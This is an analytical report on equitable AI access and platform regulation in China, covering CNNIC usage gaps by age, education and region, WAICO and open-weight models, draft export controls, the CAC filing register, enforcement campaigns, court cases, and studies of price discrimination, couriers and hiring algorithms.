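CNNIC treats the growth in AI use among older people as progress towards equitable access. In the second half of 2025, the number of AI users aged 60 or over rose by 9.4 million to 30.9 million, and the share of older internet users who use AI rose from about 13% to 18%. The share among younger internet users rose from about 51% to 60% over the same period, so the gap between the two groups grew from about 38 percentage points to 42. In relative terms the gap shrank, because younger internet users went from being 3.9 times as likely as older ones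 to use AI to being 3.4 times as likely.

Both calculations are correct, and an official could use either to suit the occasion, but the gap in percentage points is the better guide to how many older people are missing out. That gap will probably start to narrow soon, because the rate among people in their twenties can hardly rise further. Even so, if the rate among older internet users kept rising by 4.5 points every six months, it would take nearly five years to reach the December 2025 rate for younger users.

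These rates also leave out people who are offline. China has more than 300 million people aged 60 or over, and only about one in ten of them had used generative AI.

The education gap has not closed either. College-educated users made up 37.5% of the total in June 2025, according to Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*, and 38.6% in December. CNNIC highlights that the number of users without a college-level education grew by 48 million to 370 million, but this was a 15% increase, compared with about 20% among the college-educated. Sex makes much less difference, as women are 49.7% of AI users and 48.8% of internet users.

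### City, countryside and region

Equal access for the countryside is one of the government's main promises, but CNNIC's report does not break down AI users by province or by urban and rural residence. The best available substitute is internet use. Between the end of 2018 and the end of 2025, the share of rural people online rose from 38.4% to 69.5%, and the gap with cities narrowed from 36.2 percentage points to 15.6. The CAC and the agriculture ministry published these figures in a report on digital villages, which 央视新闻's *7年间农村互联网普及率升至69.5% 中国数字乡村成绩单来了* (2026) summarised.

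State spending explains much of the improvement. Under a ten-year programme described by CNNIC, the government supported fibre connections for more than 130,000 villages and 100,000 mobile base stations in rural areas. By CNNIC's calculation, the price of fixed and mobile broadband fell from 17.9% of average rural disposable income to 2.6%. This is strong evidence that the Chinese system can deliver access when the task is building infrastructure and officials can count the result.

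Digital skills have spread less evenly than internet access. In CNNIC's survey, 57.8% of urban internet users and 33.2% of rural ones had mastered at least one of the digital skills it asked about, such as copying and pasting or checking whether online information is true. Given the rates of internet use, this means about 49% of all urban residents are online and have such a skill, compared with about 23% of rural residents.

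The same data suggest that AI use is at least roughly 8 percentage points lower in the countryside, because fewer people there are online. That estimate assumes rural internet users take up AI as readily as urban ones, and the difference in skills suggests that the true gap is larger. Occupational data also suggest low rural use. Farming, forestry and fishing employ more than a fifth of China's workers, but people in those jobs make up only 2.3% of AI users. That figure may somewhat understate rural use, since some villagers could have described themselves as retired or self-employed.

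Regional inequality is clearest in investment. CNNIC estimates that companies in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong received 76% of the money invested in Chinese AI in 2025. This concentration affects where AI jobs and profits go more than who can use AI, since a chatbot works as well in Gansu as in Shanghai for anyone with a phone and a signal.

### Clinics, schools and care for older people

Studies of particular services test whether access improves anyone's life, with mixed results so far.

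In medicine, some of the best evidence concerns diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) built DeepDR-LLM, a system that reads photographs of the eye and drafts advice for family doctors. Primary care doctors correctly identified whether a patient needed referral to a specialist in 81.0% of cases without help and 92.3% with the image software. The team also compared 372 patients whose doctors used the system with 397 whose doctors did not. In the first group, patients who needed a referral were more likely to go, and newly diagnosed patients looked after themselves better. The trial took place at a single centre and did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight.

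*"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural Clinics* (2021), a field study by Dakuo Wang and colleagues, was less encouraging. The researchers interviewed 22 clinicians in six rural clinics that had received diagnostic software. The software fitted poorly with how the clinics worked, and clinicians found it hard to use and trust, though they still liked the idea of an AI assistant. The sample is small, and the software predates today's language models, which are easier to talk to. But the study exposes a weakness in official statistics, which count a clinic as having access once it has installed the software, even if its doctors avoid using it.

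The strongest studies of rural schools also concern older technology. Bianchi, Lu and Song (2022) examined a Chinese programme that sent recorded lessons by leading teachers to rural schools by satellite, reaching more than 100 million pupils. Pupils who had the lessons did better at school and later at work, with effects lasting up to ten years. Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with more than 4,000 rural schoolchildren to measure the effect of the computers themselves. Some pupils did extra exercises on a computer, some did similar exercises in a paper workbook, and others did neither. The computer programme had some benefit overall, but its effect compared with the workbook was small or zero, so most of the gain came from the extra practice.

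Together, the two studies suggest that technology helps rural pupils most when it brings them something their school lacks, such as an excellent teacher. A chatbot that writes their homework would not do that, but an AI tutor might, because it can explain a mistake in a way that a workbook cannot.

CNNIC mostly lists services for older people and does not measure results. Shanghai has more than 70 "smart" care homes with equipment such as sensor mattresses, and two ministries are testing care robots. CNNIC argues that AI people can talk to will help those who struggle with screens and keyboards. The reasons people stay offline make this plausible. Among non-users aged six or over, 47.9% do not know how to use a computer or the internet, and 30.2% cite limited literacy, including not knowing *pinyin*, the spelling system most people use to type Chinese. Only 19.5% lack a device. Speech could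 remove the typing problem, but somebody would still have to show new users how to begin and how to recognise a false answer.

### Quality of use and choice of models

Most people use AI lightly. In December 2025, users spent an average of 143 minutes in dedicated AI apps, less than five minutes a day. Phone makers' built-in assistants reached 41.4% of AI users, but people spent only 5.7 minutes a month on them. These assistants may become more useful. *7亿用户之后* (2026), an article in the telecommunications industry newspaper 人民邮电报, reports that regulators filed ten generative AI services for phones in July and September 2026. With preinstalled AI, people don't have to find an app, which could help older users most.

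In these averages, someone who asks AI about the weather counts the same as someone who uses it to run a business. In CNNIC's survey, 10.8% of users wrote or edited computer code with AI, and 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. If most of these users are office workers in large cities, AI could widen the income gap even as the access gap closes. CNNIC does not publish the purposes of use by age, income or place, so nobody can check this from its figures.

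Chinese users also have a limited choice of models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their leading models in mainland China, and the government blocks many foreign websites. China Daily (2025) reported that more than 90% of users in CNNIC's 2025 research named a Chinese model as their first choice, but this is weak evidence of preference when the main alternatives are unavailable. People can get round the blocks with a VPN, a tool that routes traffic through another country. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported in June that the authorities were tightening restrictions on VPNs and that fewer people used them than many campaigners had hoped.

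Users lose a moderate amount of technical quality. By mid-2026 the leading Chinese systems were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models, according to assessments cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Few people would notice the difference when doing homework or writing a business letter. The loss is greater for someone who wants information on a subject that Chinese models must avoid, and equal access within China only gives everyone models with those limits.

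### China's proposals for access between countries

Internet access is far more unequal between countries than within China. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026) reports figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, showing that 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2026, compared with 32% in low-income ones. China's rate on the ITU's measure is 91.8%. CNNIC's usual figure of 80.1% is lower because it uses a different definition. Mobile networks of at least 3G standard cover 97% of the world's population, so most people who are offline have a signal but lack an affordable device, money for data, or the skills to get online.

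The gap in AI use is growing too. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the developing world. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months.

China has responded with a series of proposals, each more concrete than the last:

| Date | Proposal | Content | Force |
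|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI; a larger voice for developing countries | Political statement |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on capacity building | Help for developing countries with skills, infrastructure and research | Recommendation |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Thirteen areas of work, including computing infrastructure, open-source models and standards | Political statement |
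| July 2025 | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | A permanent international body, which China offered to host in Shanghai | Treaty, ratified by China in November 2026 |

Xi Jinping announced the 2023 initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure. The initiative applies the idea of equitable access to states by calling for every country to be able to develop AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries, a clear reference to American restrictions on chip sales. Individuals appear in it mainly as beneficiaries of national progress.

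More than 140 countries, including the United States, sponsored the UN resolution, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. A few months earlier, China had backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Both resolutions cover only civilian uses, and neither requires anyone to provide funding.

WAICO could matter more, because an organisation with staff and a budget can outlast a summit. When China proposed it, officials said its purposes were to cooperate on innovation, help developing countries and coordinate AI rules. The NPC Standing Committee ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) reported that the committee's leaders had reviewed the draft decision only two days earlier.

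Neither report lists the members or describes the organisation's powers. Ratification commits China but doesn't show how many other countries will join, or whether WAICO can do more than advise. The voting rules and who funds it will matter most. If China supplied nearly all the funds, poorer members might have a formal vote but little influence.

### Training, networks and open models

China's proposals are better documented than their implementation. In September 2024 China promised to hold ten AI training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. The number of workshops is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether the officials who attended could use the training once they got home.

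CNNIC also mentions support for digital infrastructure in Africa, joint research on intelligent transport, and rural technology projects. It gives no amounts, locations or numbers of people served, though it describes village broadband in China in detail. Digital infrastructure could do more for access than any AI model in countries where two-thirds of people are offline. Only 4% of people in low-income countries have 5G coverage, compared with 86% in rich ones.

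Open-weight models are the best evidence of wider access. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, run and modify it. Users pay no licence fee and can keep their data on their own machines. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, publish many of their systems this way.

Developers in poorer countries have built on Chinese AI models. Sunbird AI, a non-profit organisation in Uganda, adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 to create Sunflower, a pair of models that handle most of the country's languages. Large companies have had little commercial reason to serve those languages, and training a model from scratch would have cost far more than a non-profit could afford. Singapore's national AI programme has also used Qwen to build a model for Southeast Asian languages.

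Wider usage figures point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated from its own data that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and attributed this partly to DeepSeek's free chatbot. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that Chinese developers had become leading suppliers of open models. But download counts do not show whether a model went to a hospital in Kenya or a start-up in California. 央视新闻 relayed CNNIC's statement that Chinese teams had made the six most-used models on a global ranking, but did not name the ranking.

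AI models with open weights still cost money to run. The largest need expensive servers, reliable electricity and engineers to maintain them. Someone with an old phone and little money for data gains nothing directly from being able to download the weights, but may benefit later if a local company uses them to build a cheap service.

### International standards

Standards are another way to shape AI abroad, since companies often have to follow them to sell in foreign markets. China's market regulator said in November 2026 that the country had led work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular uses, including factories and smart cities.

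The regulator has an interest in reporting a high number, and Xinhua does not separate finished standards from drafts. Leading a project also gives a country limited control. At the International Organization for Standardization, for example, two-thirds of the participating national members must approve a standard. But the country that writes the first draft chooses the starting point, and its companies are likely to comply before their competitors do. China and several other countries have also proposed an international guideline on generative AI risks, which covers deepfakes and "poisoning", in which someone corrupts a model by planting bad data.

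### Aid or influence

Supporters see China's programme as development policy. Khodachek and Leksyutina describe AI in China's proposals as a "global public good" and contrast this with the Genesis Mission, an American project that combines data from national laboratories with private computing power. In their view, the American approach reserves advanced AI for allies, while the Chinese one widens participation and works through the UN. They give no figures for what poorer countries have received. WAICO also complicates their account because it has its own founding agreement and could compete with the UN for attention and money.

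Critics see a bid for influence, because a country that trains its officials in Shanghai, follows standards drafted in China and runs its services on Chinese models may become reluctant to oppose Beijing. China's exports of surveillance technology add to this concern. Chinese models used abroad can also retain political controls. HRIC (2026) found in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, avoided questions about Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and the killings of 4 June 1989. If a school in another country adopted such a model, its pupils could encounter the same omissions, even though they have never been subject to Chinese law.

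The two readings are compatible, as they have been for American and European aid. A Ugandan farmer who gets advice in her own language benefits whatever Beijing's motives are. A more useful test is how easily the recipient could change supplier or alter the product. Open-weight models do well on this test because nobody can withdraw a file that a user has already downloaded, and engineers can retrain it. In 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. A ministry that depends on a Chinese company's servers, engineers and credit would find it much harder to change supplier. Critics are therefore more persuasive about infrastructure contracts than about downloadable models, although a small organisation may not have the skills to find and remove a model's political bias.

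### The draft export controls

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These controls are in tension with China's opposition to technological barriers, though the ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

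The exemptions protect much of the access that poorer countries have now. The controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, so Sunbird AI could keep the Qwen model it has already adapted. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. Sunbird AI's access to future models would depend on whether Chinese companies continued to publish them and how officials ran that procedure.

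The draft would be stricter about deploying a restricted model abroad. Suppose a health ministry in Africa wanted a Chinese company to install an advanced closed model in the ministry's own data centre, so that patient records stayed in the country. The company might need an export licence. If the ministry instead sent its questions to the company's servers over the internet, the controls would not apply, but the records might leave the country. The draft would make it easier to use Chinese AI remotely than to host it locally, which could increase the dependence that critics fear.

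The 2023 initiative promised equal rights to develop AI without exempting the most capable systems, but the draft would let Chinese officials decide which of those systems other countries may install. The United States has also restricted technology, limiting sales of advanced chips for years, and a government that believes AI could help criminals or hostile armies has reason to control some exports. The ministry has not issued a final list. Until one takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

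## Enforcement records and field studies of platforms

China's rules have changed how companies launch chatbots and label AI-made content. It is much harder to tell whether the rules have changed how companies price hotel rooms, assign deliveries or rank job applicants. Regulators publish counts of filings and deleted posts but few details of individual penalties, and outside researchers can usually test an app only by using it.

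### Filing counts

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filing for 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and features that run on an already filed model had completed the shorter registration with a local office. Earlier totals appear in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), Mills's *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (2026), and *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise.

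| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps and features registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| February 2026 | 796 | – |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of filings has grown by about 60 a month since May 2026. Registrations, which cover products built on existing models, rose from 68 in May and June to 133 in July and August and 224 in September and October, and now make up most new entries.

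Tools covered by the synthetic media rules have a separate, longer list. The consultancy Trivium China combined the two lists in *Seeking the next DeepSeek* and counted 3,739 generative tools in April 2025, of which 3,234 were on the synthetic media list. Qian reports in *China's AI Landscape* that the combined records numbered more than 6,000 by November 2025. Some models appear more than once. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model both for its own app and for the version it sells to businesses.

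These totals show that large companies take filing seriously. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries in Trivium's data, and Tencent had 52. Companies file partly because they fear punishment, but local governments also pay them to do it. Qian found that dozens of cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The register's growth may therefore partly reflect competition between cities for AI companies.

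Both datasets also leave out filings for recommendation algorithms, which include the software that dispatches couriers. The best studies of the register therefore reveal little about the systems that affect workers and shoppers most directly.

### What the public can see

A public entry for a generative tool lists the tool's name, owner, province, registration number and approval date, sometimes with a very brief description. Entries for recommendation algorithms have more headings but are hardly more informative. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the first 30 in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. The social media company Weibo described its "hot search" list as a sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate. This description is easy to guess and does not explain why one topic outranks another.

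Companies give the CAC more information about their algorithms than it publishes. Sheehan and Du learned from screenshots in the register's user manual that companies must name their training datasets, state whether the algorithm processes biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They found no sign that companies had to hand over their code. They also doubted whether officials could make full use of the information they received, citing a report that ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors.

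Some Western developers publish "model cards", short documents that may compare a model's accuracy for different demographic groups. China's public entries contain no such comparison. A woman who suspects that a job site shows her worse vacancies than it shows men may be able to look up the algorithm's owner and purpose, but not how its results differ between women and men.

Entries also go out of date. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry. Qian found that only a few developers refiled updated models in 2022 and 2023, and that the records generally do not show new versions. The public therefore cannot use the register to check whether a company has retested the model currently in use.

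On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website for filing generative AI, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and blockchain services, and closed the separate algorithm and blockchain systems. According to the CAC's notice, the new site should make it easier for companies to file and for the public to search. The notice does not mention any new public information about how the algorithms work.

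### How strict is filing?

Filing probably changes the product for public chatbots. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the procedure between April and June 2024. They described ordinary algorithm filing as largely a formality. But for public generative AI services, officials or outside agencies tested the model directly, and the company might have to adjust it several times before the CAC was satisfied. All the interviewees expected the tests to focus on content. The procedure was changing quickly at the time, so the details may be different now.

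Nobody outside the government can calculate a pass rate, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned to offer them to the public.

Scholars disagree about how to describe the system. Angela Huyue Zhang emphasises that many companies only have to register their safety assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares the procedure to licensing. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for new public models, but Zhang's description fits apps that use an already filed model. A long delay can harm a start-up even when the CAC has issued no formal refusal for the company to challenge.

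### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Once a product is on the market, regulators rely heavily on enforcement campaigns. The one most relevant to fairness ran from November 2024 to February 2025. The CAC and three other departments told platforms to correct algorithms that kept users in narrow feeds, manipulated rankings, charged regular customers more or gave couriers unreasonable deadlines. The campaign's most visible results were explanations and promises from the platforms. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, published a much fuller account of its recommendation system than the register contains.

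Later campaigns focused on AI products and content. The CAC ran one against AI misuse in 2025 and another in 2026, and the broadcasting regulator acted separately against AI-altered videos.

| Campaign | Products, sites and apps dealt with | Items removed | Accounts dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC, 2025, first phase | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| CAC, 2026, first phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
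| CAC, 2026, second phase | Over 2,400 | Over 5.6 million | Over 49,000 |
| Broadcasting regulator, to March 2026 | – | Nearly 29,000 videos | Over 100 in the first month |

The CAC announced the four-month 2026 campaign on 30 April, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The first phase targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and "data poisoning". Regulators also took down more than 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets, according to the CAC's July summary.

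The second phase dealt mainly with what people made with AI. In its September summary, the CAC lists seven groups of offences, including fake disaster footage, sexualised images of celebrities, disturbing cartoons for children and software that runs fake social media accounts. It also condemns "digital swill", such as crude AI remakes of the classic novel *Journey to the West*. Neither summary mentions unequal prices, courier deadlines or biased hiring.

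The totals are hard to interpret. The number of products dealt with in the first phase was four times higher in 2026 than in 2025, but AI use had also grown quickly. The 2026 figure was 14 times the number of generative AI services on file at the end of June, presumably because it includes small AI agents that users can create on a platform in minutes. The CAC does not estimate how much illegal material remained online or how many deletions were mistakes.

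### How regulators choose penalties

Most offenders in these campaigns lose a post or an account, which the platform usually removes on instructions from the CAC's local offices. In Zhejiang, officials individually advised major platforms, while Guangdong's office followed up specific violations with the companies responsible. Phone makers also help. Huawei's app store, for instance, added a check for filing and labels.

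When an app or AI product breaks the rules, regulators usually start by ordering the company to correct the fault. According to the September summary, the CAC reserves warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure for those that refuse. This encourages quick repairs, but a company may face little penalty for a first offence, and people it has already harmed receive nothing.

The public learns little about individual penalties. The CAC replaces parts of offenders' names with asterisks and does not disclose which account or app received which punishment. China's Administrative Penalty Law requires authorities to publish decisions with "a certain social impact", which gives them considerable discretion. Without the decisions, outsiders cannot check whether similar offenders received similar treatment.

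Regulators sometimes name large companies. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-made content effectively: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the character app Catbox, and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised those responsible. Reuters reported that the CAC gave no details of the penalties.

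The labelling rules had been in force for almost eight months by the time of the April case. Regulators had also acted in February against false content spread without AI labels, according to the contents list of the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI digest. The April case is good evidence that a major company can come under pressure over labels, but it doesn't show that the penalty was large enough to deter others. Mills (2026) notes in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for serious violations. Even the maximum fine would be small for ByteDance, which earns that amount in minutes, and missing labels might not qualify for it.

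Data protection law gives regulators stronger tools. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi more than 8 billion yuan for handling data illegally. In April 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the police announced new inspections of apps, advertising and sectors such as education, healthcare and finance. Companies risk removal of their products, suspension of business and, in serious cases, criminal charges, according to China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026). China Briefing sees the inspections more as a move towards routine enforcement than as a sudden crackdown. They may bring closer scrutiny of algorithms that rely on personal data, even if inspectors are looking for excessive data collection rather than unfair decisions.

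### The courts and public prosecutors

Courts can award compensation to injured people, which a campaign does not. The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 guidance applies existing law, mainly the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, to deepfakes, cloned voices and false statements by AI. Some lower courts had already ruled on such disputes. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan after companies used recordings of her to create and sell an AI voice without her consent. The new guidance may make such rulings more consistent, but it is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

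The best-known case on algorithmic pricing dates from 2021. A customer surnamed Hu, a high-level member of the travel site Ctrip, paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room and discovered that the hotel itself charged less than 1,400. A court in Shaoxing found fraud and ordered Ctrip to pay three times the overcharge in damages.

The case is a weak precedent for algorithmic discrimination, although the press presented it as a landmark against "big data swindling". Ctrip had promised members like Hu a discount and then displayed a price more than twice the hotel's. The court could find that misleading without establishing that an algorithm had singled her out. A customer who paid more than a neighbour but had not been promised a discount would have a harder case.

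Prosecutors can also sue on behalf of the public. The Personal Information Protection Law has allowed them to do so over personal data since 2021. On 6 November 2026 the NPC Standing Committee adopted a separate law on public-interest suits, but Xinhua's announcement does not describe its scope.

They can also reach some algorithms through the data those algorithms use. Prosecutors in Hangzhou sued the operator of a short-video app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. Its algorithm recommended videos of children to users who liked watching them, and one of those users abused children he had found through the app. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to change the app and pay 1.5 million yuan.

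The Hangzhou case is a useful precedent for feeds, prices and credit scores based on personal data. It is less useful to couriers with impossible deadlines, because the deadlines cause the harm, not misuse of their data. Prosecutors also choose which public-interest suits to bring, so a victim can report a problem but cannot make them sue.

### Price discrimination

Complaints about price discrimination became common around 2018, when users of travel, shopping and ride-hailing apps posted screenshots of different prices for the same thing. In a 2019 Beijing Consumer Association survey, 57% of respondents said they had experienced such discrimination, according to Ahmed's *One understanding of algorithmic discrimination in China*. The companies denied the practice and attributed the differences to discounts for new users and changes in stock. Some academics also doubted the self-reports.

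The survey is good evidence of distrust but does not establish how common the practice is. Two friends who compare prices may see different ones because they searched a minute apart or because one has a coupon. People are also more likely to notice and remember paying too much than getting a bargain.

An audit can rule out some of these alternative explanations. Two testers stand in the same place and request the same ride at the same moment, using accounts that differ in only one respect, such as how often the owner has used the app. They repeat the test many times because fares fluctuate, then swap phones but keep their own accounts. The device matters if the higher price moves with the phone, but the customer's history is the more likely cause if the price stays with the account.

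In 2020 a team led by Sun Jinyun of Fudan University took more than 800 rides in five Chinese cities. iPhone users were more likely than other users to get a more expensive type of car, and their average discount was about 2 yuan, compared with about 4 yuan for other users. This is better evidence than screenshots because the researchers planned the trips and recorded them consistently.

It still does not prove that a platform raised fares for people with expensive phones. The accounts may have differed in age, past spending or coupons, and a platform that gives bigger discounts to infrequent users could produce the same pattern without using phone data. Only the company's code and records could confirm which data the algorithm used. The results also describe the apps of 2020, before the current rules.

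Even a proven difference in price may be lawful. Under China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms, discounts for new users within a reasonable period can justify different prices. A regulator or court therefore has to decide whether the reason for a difference is acceptable, which an outside audit can rarely establish.

Ahmed adds that the public debate has paid too little attention to who loses. Higher prices for iPhone owners would fall largely on people with higher incomes, while higher prices for loyal customers may fall on older people who find it difficult to compare prices on several apps. Both practices exploit customers' data, but the second widens existing inequality much more.

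### Food couriers

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* (人物) published an investigation into couriers "trapped in the system". It reported that the time limit for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Couriers who ran late could lose pay, so many sped, rode against the traffic or ignored red lights. The software used data from these faster trips and could lower its estimate of the time the next courier needed.

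The companies reacted almost at once. Ele.me gave customers a button to allow the courier five or ten extra minutes, and Meituan promised an extra eight minutes of flexibility. Critics objected that Ele.me's button made customers responsible for a deadline the company had set.

In July 2021 seven government bodies issued guidance on couriers' rights. Platforms were to "take the middle" (算法取中) when setting the number of orders and the required punctuality, rather than judge couriers by "the strictest algorithm", and to pay them at least the local minimum wage. The guidance had no penalties, but binding rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022, within 18 months of the article. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) lists investigative journalism among the influences on China's AI rules, and the couriers' case is a good example.

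Meituan later changed parts of its system. In 2021 it said that it estimates delivery times in several ways and gives the courier the longest result. In late 2024, during the campaign on algorithms, it promised to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025. These are important commitments on the practices *Renwu* criticised, but they are the company's own statements and do not show what happened to couriers' income or safety.

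A longer deadline may not slow couriers down. In an invented example, a courier earns 8 yuan per order and delivers 40 orders a day, for 320 yuan. If the platform relaxes its deadlines but cuts the rate to 7 yuan, the courier needs 46 orders to earn the same. The courier may then carry more orders at once and hurry as much as before, but a study that measured only deadlines would record an improvement.

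Accident figures have a similar weakness. *Renwu* cited Shanghai police data showing that a courier was killed or injured every two and a half days, on average, in the first half of 2017. Calculating the risk per courier or per trip would also require the number of couriers or trips. Without those numbers, a later rise in injuries could mean more dangerous work or just more deliveries.

The best test of the 2021 guidance would compare deadlines, pay per order and injuries per million deliveries before and after it took effect. The platforms hold most of these data, and independent researchers rely largely on interviews and small surveys. The price war among Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com, which began in 2025, makes later comparisons harder because subsidies changed both pay and the number of orders. The August 2026 draft of the road traffic law would forbid platforms from making couriers break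 traffic rules, which suggests that the government does not consider the problem solved.

### Hiring algorithms

Hiring has received far less attention than couriers or prices. *Tackling Global AI Hiring Bias* (Li and Best, 2025) reviewed 265 academic papers in Chinese and English. All 43 Chinese-language papers were legal analysis or policy research, and none studied job seekers' experiences. Twelve of the 55 papers by researchers based only in the EU did, as did 14 of the 91 by researchers based only in the United States.

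The Chinese papers discussed discrimination by sex, age and disability but, unlike the American and European ones, not by race. They proposed improvements to the law without measuring how often discrimination occurred. The review covers only academic papers, and companies or regulators may have done unpublished tests.

For the English-language study *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2024), the economists Shuo Zhang and Peter Kuhn created pairs of fictitious applicants, identical except for sex, on four Chinese job boards. Most differences in the recommended jobs were modest, but jobs shown only to women had lower advertised pay and required less experience. The wording of the advertisements differed more, and women saw more stereotypically female language. Zhang and Kuhn concluded that the differences came mainly from the algorithms' direct use of applicants' declared sex, and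 that recruiters' reactions contributed little.

This is strong evidence that the software treated men and women unequally, because the researchers kept everything else in the profiles the same. It doesn't show how many real women missed out on a better job, since applicants can search for vacancies themselves and employers still choose whom to hire.

Official records provide little information about the use of AI in employment. Trivium found 44 generative tools for human resources or recruitment in the register, but it used an AI model to sort the entries by sector, so the number is approximate. The register normally omits software that an employer uses only internally. Under a law on women's rights in force since 2023, prosecutors can bring a public-interest case over violations of women's equal employment rights, whether a manager or a program made the decision.

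A well-known penalty against a Chinese company for biased hiring software came from the United States. In August 2023 iTutorGroup, an online education company, settled a case with the US employment discrimination regulator, which had accused it of rejecting more than 200 applicants because of their age. The case depended on an applicant who noticed the pattern, a regulator willing to pursue it and a statute that prohibited age discrimination. Chinese employment law does not expressly list age among the main prohibited grounds for discrimination.

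### Fast enforcement or selective enforcement?

Supporters of China's approach can point to its speed. The government issued guidance within a year of the courier investigation, while the EU adopted its directive on platform work nearly three years after the European Commission proposed it in December 2021. Regulators can also act through a few large companies. Once Huawei checks for filing and labels in its app store, thousands of developers have to comply without regulators inspecting each one.

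However, a fast reaction is not necessarily an effective one. Regulators can show that a post has disappeared or that an app now displays a label, but they have published no comparable evidence that regular customers pay fairer prices or that couriers have fewer accidents.

Critics argue that enforcement is selective and follows the Party's priorities. The broadcasting regulator's campaign supports their argument. It targeted altered videos of classic television dramas, revolutionary history and heroic figures, and platforms removed more than 23,000 videos in the first month, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026). A comic video about a revolutionary hero may harm nobody but still conflict with the official account of history. The investigation that led to Didi's fine raises similar suspicions, because it began days after the company listed in New York against the wishes of Chinese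 regulators.

Regulators seem to respond to popular complaints as well as to the Party's concerns, especially when the complaint is about a private company. The campaign of 2024 and 2025 dealt with prices and couriers, both subjects of widespread public anger. Almost any government would also object to much of what the CAC removed in 2026, such as fake disaster footage and sexual content involving minors.

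Practical difficulty is another explanation for the pattern. An official can spot a missing label in seconds, but proving price discrimination requires records of many transactions and a judgment about which differences are reasonable. Even a politically neutral regulator would therefore punish more labelling failures than unfair prices. This explanation is weaker in China than elsewhere because the CAC already collects non-public information about algorithms and can order a platform to provide more. It could audit a hotel site's prices or a job board's recommendations and publish the results without revealing any code.

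## Tests of Chinese AI models for bias and censorship

Researchers can test a chatbot by questioning it, so they know far more about how Chinese AI models answer than about how Chinese platforms set prices or rank job applicants. Tests consistently find that models made in China refuse or evade political questions about China much more often than American models do. Tests published in 2026 found this in current models too. There is less evidence on social bias, such as prejudice against women or rural migrants, and most of it is older.

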